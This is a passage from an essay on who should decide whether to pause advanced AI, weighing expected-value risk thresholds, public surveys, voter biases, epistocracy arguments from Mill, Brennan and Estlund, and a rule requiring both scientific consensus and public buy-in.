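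The comparison is very different when the question is how much risk to accept. A tendency that most voters share may be a value the vote is supposed to measure rather than a bias to remove. Small panels measure such values poorly. If 60% of the public would give up some medical progress for a lower risk of extinction, even a random panel of five would have a majority against that trade about a third of the time. Experts are not a random sample of the public, so a panel of experts may misrepresent it more often.

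A ballot on pausing AI combines the question of how likely a catastrophe is with the question of whether reducing that risk is worth the cost of a pause. A majority that misjudges the probability can therefore vote for a pause that its own values would not support. The vote is most likely to do better than the panel if voters have already seen a range of expert estimates, know what a pause would cost, and disagree mainly about whether the reduction in risk is worth it.

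## How accurate does public judgment need to be?

A ballot on pausing AI needs only a yes or a no, so a voter can be badly wrong about the chance of catastrophe and still vote as a perfectly informed person with her values would. She only has to be on the right side of a threshold. Suppose that advanced AI would bring benefits worth $B$ but has a probability $p$ of causing a loss $L$. If she goes by expected loss, she should refuse the risk when

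$$pL > B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{B}{L}.$$

The threshold is the benefit she would give up divided by the loss. If she values the benefits as much as saving 8 million lives, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, her threshold is 0.1%.

Someone who puts the risk at 2%, like the median graduate in the survey that accompanied the XPT, should then refuse it. Someone who puts it at 15%, like the median American in Rethink Priorities' survey, should refuse it too, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't affect the decision. But when the question changed, the same graduates gave a median of 1 in 30 million, and anyone who believes that figure should accept the risk.

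Mistakes also do the least harm when the true risk is close to the threshold. If the true chance is 0.12% and a voter accepts the risk because she thinks it is 0.08%, her error leads to an expected loss of 1.6 million lives. If the true chance is 2%, the expected loss from the same vote is 152 million lives.

This assumes that refusing removes the whole risk, which few laws would do. If a law removes only a fraction $f$ of it, the threshold rises to $B/(fL)$. A law that gives up the same benefits but removes a tenth of the risk has a threshold of 1%, so the 2% and 15% estimates still lead to the same vote. If it removes a hundredth, the threshold is 10%, and the two estimates lead to opposite votes. So a rough idea of the risk is enough to judge a law that gives up few benefits and removes much of the risk, but not one that gives up large benefits and removes little of it.

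### How much risk would an economist accept?

To find her threshold, a voter has to compare prosperity with survival. Jones, an economist at Stanford, made that comparison with standard economic models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, and from that figure Jones put the value of a year of life at six times average annual consumption.

In his simplest model, each year of using AI makes everyone 10% richer but might end the world. The gain is 10% of consumption and the loss is six times consumption, so using AI is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below 0.1/6, or about 1.7%. Under one common assumption about how much people value getting richer, a society facing a 1% yearly risk should use AI for 40 years. Over that time it would face a one-in-three chance of extinction and, if it survived, become 55 times as rich. With a 2% yearly risk, it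 should stop immediately, so misjudging the risk by a factor of two would be disastrous.

In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction and raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The highest acceptable risk depends mostly on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is higher, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing cannot rise above a fixed limit.

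| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Acceptable risk if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the model, with a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1%, because well-being has an upper limit and people who already live well are not far below it. A large enough fall in ordinary deaths, however, can make up for a large risk of extinction, because the model treats dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe as equally bad for the person who dies.

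Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones found that with infinite wealth, giving more weight to later years lowered it from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halved death rates, the same change raised it from 30% to 91%, since all later generations would live longer too. I would not rely on the second result, because it assumes that a society without AI never finds the cures that would halve death rates. A society that only pauses AI would find them later.

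Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions. They ask what risk a benevolent planner, an imaginary ruler who maximizes everyone's welfare, would accept in return for 30% annual growth. They find a limit of 0.28% when they discount future wellbeing by 3% a year and use their preferred risk aversion of 1.5.

Much of the gap between the two papers comes from how they value being alive. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to the minimum needed to survive, and their results fit a world in which people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. In that world, the value of life is already so close to its maximum that there is hardly anything to gain. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their equations and Jones's.

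| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Limit if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At Jones's average consumption figure of $40,000, a value of 430 puts a year of life at $17 million, about 70 times what Jones uses. So the 0.28% limit follows from an unusually high value on life as well as from ordinary caution. But Jones's value may be too low for this purpose, because it comes from small risks to individuals, and he concedes that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

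These limits matter as much as the forecasts. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and its experts put it at 6%. With a limit of 0.28%, both groups should refuse the risk, and with a limit of 29%, both should accept it. They should vote differently only if the limit is between their estimates, as Jones's 4.9% is. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, whose median estimate was in the 40–60% range, should refuse under nearly all of these assumptions.

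Voters can also have different risk thresholds without anyone being mistaken. Jones points out that poor people gain more from growth and so have reason to accept more risk than rich people do. Growiec and Prettner worry that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusual willingness to gamble.

Less drastic policies have lower thresholds. If a life is valued at $10 million, a safety measure that costs $1,000 per person is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of dying by at least 1 in 10,000. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its income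 during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

### What risk would the public accept?

Researchers can also ask people for their thresholds directly. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying kills about 150 people a year, or one passenger in 30 million per flight. (The graduates' lower estimate of extinction risk was also 1 in 30 million, by coincidence.) To keep expected deaths from AI to 150 a year, the annual chance of extinction would have to stay below about 1 in 53 million.

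People probably would not insist that AI be as safe as flying if it meant giving something up. When the survey offered a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life in return for a 1% risk of catastrophe, only half refused. If the other half would have accepted, at least 44% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying but would also take a 1% risk of catastrophe for those benefits. The aviation question mentioned no benefit to give up, so it measured how safe people would ideally like AI to be more than how much risk they would accept.

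Noetel, a psychologist who favours stricter regulation, also reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay. These questions are better than those in most polls on a pause because they state how much the delay would reduce the risk.

The threshold should be higher for lesser harms than for extinction. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a report by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says two-thirds of US adults think advanced AI without proper safeguards is likely (at least a 61% chance) to cause "significant harm to humanity". If that harm were a hundredth as bad as extinction, a voter with a 0.1% threshold for extinction should have a 10% threshold for the harm.

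### Which way do the biases push?

A bias changes a vote only if it moves someone across her threshold. The table lists the main biases that might do so, including one that CFG adds, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth.

| Tendency | Push on a vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | More caution | People rate dreaded hazards as riskier and want stricter rules |
| Unfamiliarity | Little, until an accident | A failure of a poorly understood technology seems to warn of worse |
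| Scope insensitivity | Less caution about extinction | Concern rises far more slowly than the number of deaths |
| Forgetting future generations | Less caution | Voters leave out part of the loss |
| Overweighting stated small probabilities | More caution | A 0.1% chance affects choices as if it were larger |
| Judging by experience | Less caution | Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe |
| Probability neglect | Either | People may fear a minuscule risk, or fail to react when a risk grows |
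| Availability | Either | Concern is low before a vivid incident and high after it |
| Underestimating exponential growth | Less caution | Dangerous systems seem further away than they are |
| Overlooking what a ban would cost | More caution | Voters notice the danger but not the lost benefits |
| Cultural cognition | Either | People adopt the view that suits their group |

More of these tendencies lead to too little caution than to too much, but the count doesn't show which way people err overall, because one strong bias can outweigh several weak ones. Even the combined effect of two of them, overweighting small probabilities and scope insensitivity, is unknown, because it depends on how fast people's concern rises with the number of deaths.

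The direction of the public's error also depends on when a vote is held and how the question is worded. The same electorate might be too relaxed in a quiet year and too alarmed a week after a break-in by AI agents. A question that mentions extinction but not the medicines that would be lost encourages more caution than one that mentions the medicines but not extinction. A bias that raises someone's risk estimate from 2% to 15% changes her vote if her threshold is 5%, but not if it is 0.1%, because both estimates are above that.

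Indirect evidence doesn't settle the matter either. CFG tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction warnings had the least potential to mobilize people in every demographic group. This suggests that few people will campaign over extinction, but people might still vote for a ban if someone else put it on the ballot. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to have people vote given a stated risk, loss and benefit, then compare the result with how much the same people say a life and a year's delay are worth.

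### A needless pause or a missed catastrophe

Voters can mistakenly stop an AI that would have been safe, or allow one that kills everyone. A voter who would stop an AI if its chance of killing everyone were above 0.1% is treating the second mistake as about 1,000 times as bad as the first. Her threshold already accounts for how bad extinction is, so if she lowers it again for that reason, she counts the same loss twice.

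The precautionary argument also rests on the claim that only one of the mistakes is reversible. A government can pause AI while researchers learn more and lift the pause if they find that AI is safe, but Growiec and Prettner expect that humans could not take back control from an AI that had seized it.

A voter also doesn't have to know which forecasters are right. Suppose she thinks the risk is probably 1 in 30 million, but sees a 10% chance that the forecasters who say 2% are right. Her overall estimate is then about 0.2%, twice the 0.1% threshold. Any chance above 5% would put her over the threshold. This is a strong argument for caution under uncertainty, but it becomes absurd if the threshold is very low. With a threshold of one in a billion, she would have to act on any stranger's prediction that the world will end, unless she was almost perfectly certain it was wrong. She should also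 weigh optimists' claims about new cures in the same way, even if she doubts them.

The main objection is that delay would also cause deaths, because those cures would arrive later. In Jones's optimistic scenario, AI halves a yearly death rate of 1%. Among 8 billion people, that would prevent 40 million deaths a year at first, so each year of delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by half a percentage point to prevent as many deaths as it causes. By this count, extinction would kill as many people as 200 years of needless delay.

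In this scenario, the Australians' ten-year delay would result in 400 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If "catastrophe" means extinction, cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points would save 360 million lives in expectation, nearly as many as the delay would lose. If it means the death of a tenth of humanity, as in the XPT, the delay would save only 36 million. A 50-year delay would result in 2 billion deaths, more than even eliminating a 5% risk of extinction would prevent in expectation. However, the calculation is biased against delay, because it assumes that AI would halve death rates as soon as it arrived and gives no value to future generations. If AI prevented only 4 million deaths a year, the ten-year delay would result in 40 million deaths, and would be well worth it if catastrophe means extinction.

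Delay could also leave humanity exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics, that AI might help prevent. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI might equally make those dangers worse, and that they are much smaller than the risk from an AI nobody can control. But their reply depends on a high estimate of AI risk, which is part of the disagreement.

A needless pause may also be harder to reverse than the precautionary argument implies. Nobody can identify the patients who died because a drug arrived ten years late, so their deaths create little pressure to end the pause. And if nobody builds the system, people may never learn that it was safe. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for the first few years, if researchers use them to remove the largest risks. Once another year of work would lower the chance of extinction by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 lives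 in expectation. To justify keeping the pause, voters would then need to believe that AI could save fewer lives than that in a year.

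## Should the decision go to those who know more?

When voters misjudge the risk from AI, the loss also falls on people who voted the other way, children, and foreigners who had no vote. Some philosophers conclude that power over high-stakes decisions should go to those who know more. They defend epistocracy, in which political power depends by law on knowledge or competence. Most of them want something milder than rule by a council of scientists. Under the best-known proposals, an ordinary citizen could qualify by passing a test.

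### Extra votes and excluded voters

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill argues that everyone should have a vote but that educated people should have more than one. He imagines two people who share an interest and disagree about what to do. One of them has to give way, and Mill thinks it is worse if the wiser one does. He exempts private matters, in which each person may follow her own opinion. The risk of extinction is not a private matter, because nobody can run it alone or opt out of it.

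Mill proposed extra votes for graduates, members of the professions, and anyone who passed a voluntary exam open to even the poorest citizen. But he held that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else.

General education is a poor guide to judgment about AI catastrophe. The people in the XPT survey, whose estimates changed so much with how the question was asked, were all college graduates, so Mill would have given them extra votes. If only AI experts got extra votes, each would need a great many to have much influence, because there are so few experts. If one voter in 1,000 is an AI expert, two votes each would give the experts about 0.2% of the total. To hold a quarter of the votes, each expert would need 333.

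The philosopher Jason Brennan starts instead from the people who have to live with the decision. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines a jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant. Enforcing that verdict would be unjust, even if the defendant was guilty. From this he derives a "competence principle" that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, because of a decision made incompetently or by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. He argues that voters hold the same kind of power as jurors, and that an exam should exclude badly incompetent people from voting.

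The principle applies to each decision separately. A defendant whose jury was careless gains nothing from learning that the same jurors judged 99 other cases well. This makes it especially suited to extinction, because a democracy that usually decides well, and corrects its mistakes at the next election, would have no next election after a fatal one. Suppose a country makes 50 decisions about whether to allow more powerful AI systems, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake. Its chance of avoiding them all is

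$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%.$$

If better judges halved the chance of a mistake each time, the country's chance of survival would rise to 78%. Even slightly better judgment would therefore be very valuable, if anyone could show who has it.

Brennan doesn't claim to show that the decision should go to those who know more. His principle gives a reason to exclude incompetent people, not a reason to put any particular experts in charge. If nobody can competently estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, the principle counts against experts as well as voters. Brennan is writing about governments, which impose decisions by force, but he reasons partly from the idea that nobody should expose others to undue risk without taking adequate care, and that applies to AI companies too. Someone who uses that argument against a referendum can't consistently leave the decision to a few executives unless those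 executives have shown that they are competent and morally reasonable.

Other philosophers question whether excluding voters would make anyone safer. In *Against Epistocracy*, Moraro (2018) argues that Brennan confuses competence with trustworthiness. An AI developer could pass any exam on the technology and still risk other people's lives to protect the value of her shares. In *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation*, Malcolm accepts that voters need more competence when the consequences are more serious, which would set the highest standard for a vote about extinction. But he wants everyone to keep the vote, because restricting it cannot guarantee a competent decision. He thinks political parties should take on much of the burden of ensuring competence by offering voters only sound options.

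### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, accepts that political questions can have right answers and that some people know more of them than others, but he denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he replies to the would-be ruler: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know what someone should eat without having the right to control that person's meals.

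The nutritionist comparison is weaker for AI, because what one person eats does not endanger anyone else. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund explains that his question is not rhetorical, because some people can have legitimate authority over others. But he requires a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise enough to rule.

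People would disagree about what an exam on AI should cover, and whoever wrote the questions would have a large influence on the result of the referendum. Most of the machine-learning experts in Field's survey did not know the theory of instrumental convergence, and those who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. An exam that included the theory would therefore exclude many trained engineers and produce a more worried electorate, while an exam on programming would exclude most of the philosophers who developed the theory.

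Estlund calls his other argument in *Why Not Epistocracy?* the demographic objection. He grants that education helps people govern wisely, but educated people may also have biases that cancel the benefit. If they are disproportionately white, rich or male, a government could correct for this by giving extra votes only to a subset of them that is demographically representative of the public. But it could not correct for a bias that nobody has thought of or can measure. Estlund thinks a reasonable suspicion of such a bias, without proof, is enough to make extra votes for the educated unacceptable.

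There is some evidence for this suspicion about AI experts. The experts in the German study were mostly men, and they gave benefits relatively more weight than the public did. Some experts would also gain or lose money depending on the decision. None of this shows that they would vote worse than the public, but the worry is not unreasonable.

One of Brennan's two main replies is that democracies already exclude people on grounds that not everyone could reasonably accept. Voting-age laws bar some well-informed 17-year-olds and admit many ignorant adults. He thinks a good exam would be about as unjust as those laws. He thinks it is worse to enforce the decisions of incompetent voters, which he compares to enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries.

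His other reply is that the demographic objection applies to democracy too, because richer people, older people and ethnic majorities are more likely to vote. *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (Brennan, 2020) ranks eight systems by how much extra power they give to advantaged groups. Two kinds of epistocracy give these groups less extra power than ordinary elections do. In an "enfranchisement lottery", the government picks citizens at random, pays them to learn about the issues, and lets only them vote. In "enlightened preference voting", everyone votes and takes a test of political knowledge, and statisticians then estimate how the whole public would have voted if fully informed.

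To illustrate how this estimate works, suppose half the voters are women and half are men. The table gives invented figures for each group's support for a pause in AI development.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Support among low scorers | 75% | 50% |
| Support among high scorers | 68% | 36% |
| Share who score high | 20% | 40% |

The pause wins with 59% if everyone's vote counts equally but loses with 47% if only high scorers may vote, partly because two-thirds of the high scorers are men. The enlightened estimate uses the high scorers' levels of support, 68% among women and 36% among men, but gives women and men equal weight again, so the pause wins with 52%.

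This answers the demographic objection for characteristics that statisticians record, but not for the hidden ones that worry Estlund. If high scorers opposed a pause because many owned technology shares, and the survey didn't ask about shares, the estimate would attribute the shareholders' opinion to the entire public. The method also assumes that people who learned more would come to think like those who already know more. Kahan and colleagues found that better-informed people disagreed more about climate change along cultural lines, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

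Brennan himself ranks his original proposal, restricting the vote, last of the eight systems, and Mill's extra votes seventh. The lottery looks the most promising for AI because it selects citizens on equal terms and gives them time to learn. But somebody would still have to choose their teachers, who may disagree about nearly all the important questions.

Several philosophers think Estlund's objections prove too much. Thomas Mulligan argues that they would be fatal to democracy and every other plausible system. Gibbons (2025) argues in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* that the reasoning behind the demographic objection applies beyond epistocracy. If they are right, the choice depends more on which system would make better decisions, and Brennan admits that nobody knows how well voter exams would work. He suggests trying them first in one US state, preferably one with little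 corruption, such as New Hampshire. That is sensible for taxes or schools, where other states can learn from a failure, but it would not work for a decision to build dangerous AI, because a fatal mistake in one state would also kill people in the others.

### The people who bear the risk

People exposed to a danger may have a claim to a say in decisions about it even if they would not judge it well. Mill called it a "personal injustice" to deny someone the ordinary privilege of having her voice counted in matters that affect her as much as anyone else. As Turner points out, this fits awkwardly with Mill's case for giving educated people extra votes. Incompetent people have no claim to a vote if votes exist to produce good decisions, but if everyone affected by a decision is owed a vote, it is less clear why an educated person should get two.

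Medical ethics is a useful comparison. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer critical of Sunstein's case for technocratic regulation notes that the rules adopted after the Nuremberg trials require a patient's free and informed consent even when the treatment is meant to help. A surgeon's greater knowledge does not remove the need for that consent. The reviewer wants both expert analysis and public deliberation.

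Consent can't work the same way for a risk that covers everyone. If each person had a veto, one objector could stop everyone else from building advanced AI, but someone with cancer could also veto any delay to a possible cure. So people can reasonably claim at most a fair share in the decision. A national vote wouldn't provide even that, since Americans are about 4% of the people an American AI system could kill.

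The specialists who study such risks differ from the people exposed to them in their values as well as their knowledge. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised the field from inside it. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argue that the field's most influential work relies on three uncommon beliefs:

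- transhumanism, the view that there is value in humans becoming, or creating, radically enhanced beings
- total utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total amount of wellbeing, including that of people who would not otherwise exist
- strong longtermism, the view that, in some situations at least, we should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future

These beliefs can affect even the definition of a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp object that this puts nuclear extinction in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. A permanent ban on superintelligent AI could also count as an existential catastrophe if it kept humanity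 from reaching that level. Voters who support a ban to prevent a catastrophe presumably define catastrophe differently.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of what its future should contain. They also want a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations. They acknowledge that an unrepresentative view can still be true. Some readers in the effective altruism movement, where many of these ideas are popular, objected that they criticise the three beliefs without refuting them.

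A stronger reply is that people can worry about AI without holding these beliefs. The death of 8 billion people would be terrible on almost any moral view, and Jones found that large spending on AI safety is usually justified even if future generations count for nothing. The XPT's estimates were about numbers of deaths, so they don't depend on a vision of the ideal future either. Cremer and Kemp's criticism therefore undermines specialists' recommendations about how much to sacrifice for safety more than their estimates of the chance that everyone dies.

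### Voters choose the goals

Thomas Christiano, a democratic theorist, proposes a division of labour that would let the public settle questions of value without mastering the technology. Citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, while politicians and specialists work out how to achieve those aims. Brennan quotes Christiano as conceding that citizens can hardly meet even moderate standards for beliefs about how to achieve aims, because that would require an immense amount of social science. Christiano does expect voters to be capable of moral judgment, which Attila Mraz describes as the minimal competence on which Christiano bases the right to vote.

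For AI, voters could decide how many years of medical progress they would give up to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Specialists would then compare a pause with compulsory testing or limits on computing power, since they are most reliable when comparing options.

But a choice of means can affect values that the voters never mentioned. A ban on superintelligence might require the government to monitor private computers, as the mayor of Bloomington feared. Voters who asked only for safety would not have said how much privacy they were willing to lose. Specialists would need to ask them instead of treating the question as a technical detail.

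Voters also have to know whether specialists have done what they were asked to do. Christiano thinks voters can rely on people whose knowledge overlaps. A legislator may not understand a technical paper, but her adviser may understand enough to question its authors, and other scientists can expose a false claim. He also thinks expert opinion should filter out policies based on theories that no competent specialist accepts. This filter would remove rather few policies on AI catastrophe, because competent specialists defend estimates of its probability from well below 1% to above 50%.

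This disagreement is also a problem for epistocracy. Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that even if citizens have reason to follow experts, they may have reason to follow different ones, so no expert gains general authority over them all. If the highest risk society would accept lay between the estimates of the XPT's AI experts and those of its superforecasters, choosing which group to follow would decide the policy.

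### Can laypeople pick the right experts?

A person can judge competently by relying on someone better informed. Brennan describes a voter named Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but knows that her clever and reasonable sister has endorsed one. A written exam would not easily detect Sally's competence. It is unclear whether most people can recognise a reliable adviser as well as Sally does.

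Experiments suggest that people can judge whom to believe when they find out who was right. In a study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007), people found a confident witness in a court case more believable than a hesitant one until they learned that both had made the same mistake. They then found the witness who had been unsure about that detail more believable. They were using calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, without any training in it.

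Without such feedback, confidence can be persuasive. Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) showed people the forecasts of two financial advisers, one well calibrated and the other overconfident. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, even though they could compare the forecasts with how the shares had performed. An adviser who says 95% seems to know more than one who says 70%, and people need to see many forecasts to notice that the first is wrong too often. An AI expert who firmly puts the risk of catastrophe at 0% or 99% may have the same advantage, and there will be no series of catastrophes against which to check his forecasts.

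Politics can also keep people from turning to those who know more. Joseph Marks and colleagues (2019), including Sunstein, rewarded people for accurately sorting coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. Participants could see other people's political opinions and how well they did at the task. When participants needed help, they often turned to people who shared their politics, even when others were better at the task.

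Kahan and colleagues (2011) found a stronger effect on a divisive subject. They showed Americans a fictional scientist with excellent credentials, whose book called climate change either a serious danger or an unsettled question. When the book called it a danger, people with individualist values were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians to consider him an expert. When it called the evidence unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to do so. Judging experts by their conclusions is sometimes reasonable. Anyone with good grounds for believing that smoking causes cancer should think less of a doctor who denies it. But people who choose experts this way can't use them to correct their own mistakes.

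The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) listed evidence a layperson can use to decide which experts to trust, including their track record, credentials, financial interests, performance in debate and support from other experts. Most of this evidence is weak for AI catastrophe. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and credentials and support from other experts don't help much when well-qualified people disagree. Financial interests are easier to check, so voters can at least be suspicious when a developer says its own system is safe. A government that appoints an expert council has to choose its members using the same weak evidence, so taking the decision away from voters doesn't avoid the problem.

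### A rule with two conditions

If a society can trust neither experts nor the public alone, it could require both to agree. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

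The rule avoids Mill's ranking of citizens, because everyone's vote still counts equally. It also gives scientists less power than most forms of epistocracy, because they can keep the ban on superintelligence in place by disagreeing but can't lift it on their own.

How well the rule prevents mistakes depends on whether the public judges independently of the scientists. Suppose that when a system is unsafe, scientists wrongly agree that it is safe 10% of the time, and the public wrongly accepts it 30% of the time. When a system is safe, scientists fail to agree that it is 30% of the time, and the public refuses it 40% of the time. In the last row, the public's judgment depends on the scientists': once they agree that a system is safe, the public accepts it 90% of the time if it is unsafe and 80% of the time if it is safe. All these figures are invented.

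| Who must agree | Unsafe system allowed | Safe system blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists only | 10% | 30% |
| Public only | 30% | 40% |
| Both, judging independently | 3% | 58% |
| Both, with the public influenced by scientists | 9% | 44% |

If scientists and voters judge independently, requiring both to agree prevents most dangerous mistakes. But voters would probably learn about safety mainly from scientists, so a mistaken consensus would mislead them too. In the last row, requiring public buy-in lowers the chance of allowing an unsafe system only from 10% to 9%, while blocking many more safe ones.

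The better reason for requiring public buy-in is that people may have reasons other than safety to reject a system that scientists correctly call safe. They might want humans to keep governing themselves, or object to a few companies owning the technology. Requiring scientists to judge the system safe protects people from a majority that badly wants cheaper medicine or higher growth and has persuaded itself that the danger is small.

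The rule would not stop a criminal from using a less powerful AI to make a virus, or a developer from secretly ignoring the ban. Public buy-in in one country also does not give people elsewhere a say. And a needless ban could last indefinitely, because it stays in force until both conditions are met. A stubborn minority of scientists could keep it in place if "broad" meant nearly unanimous, and an early version of Bloomington's ordinance would have let 5% of voters do the same.

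Whether something can be done "safely" also depends on how much risk is acceptable. Two scientists could agree that a system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone but disagree about whether to call it safe. If the consensus depends on that word, scientists decide how much risk to accept, which the rule seems to leave to the public. They could instead publish their estimates of the remaining risk, their disagreements, and the likely downsides of waiting. Voters would hear these estimates before deciding whether to accept the risk.
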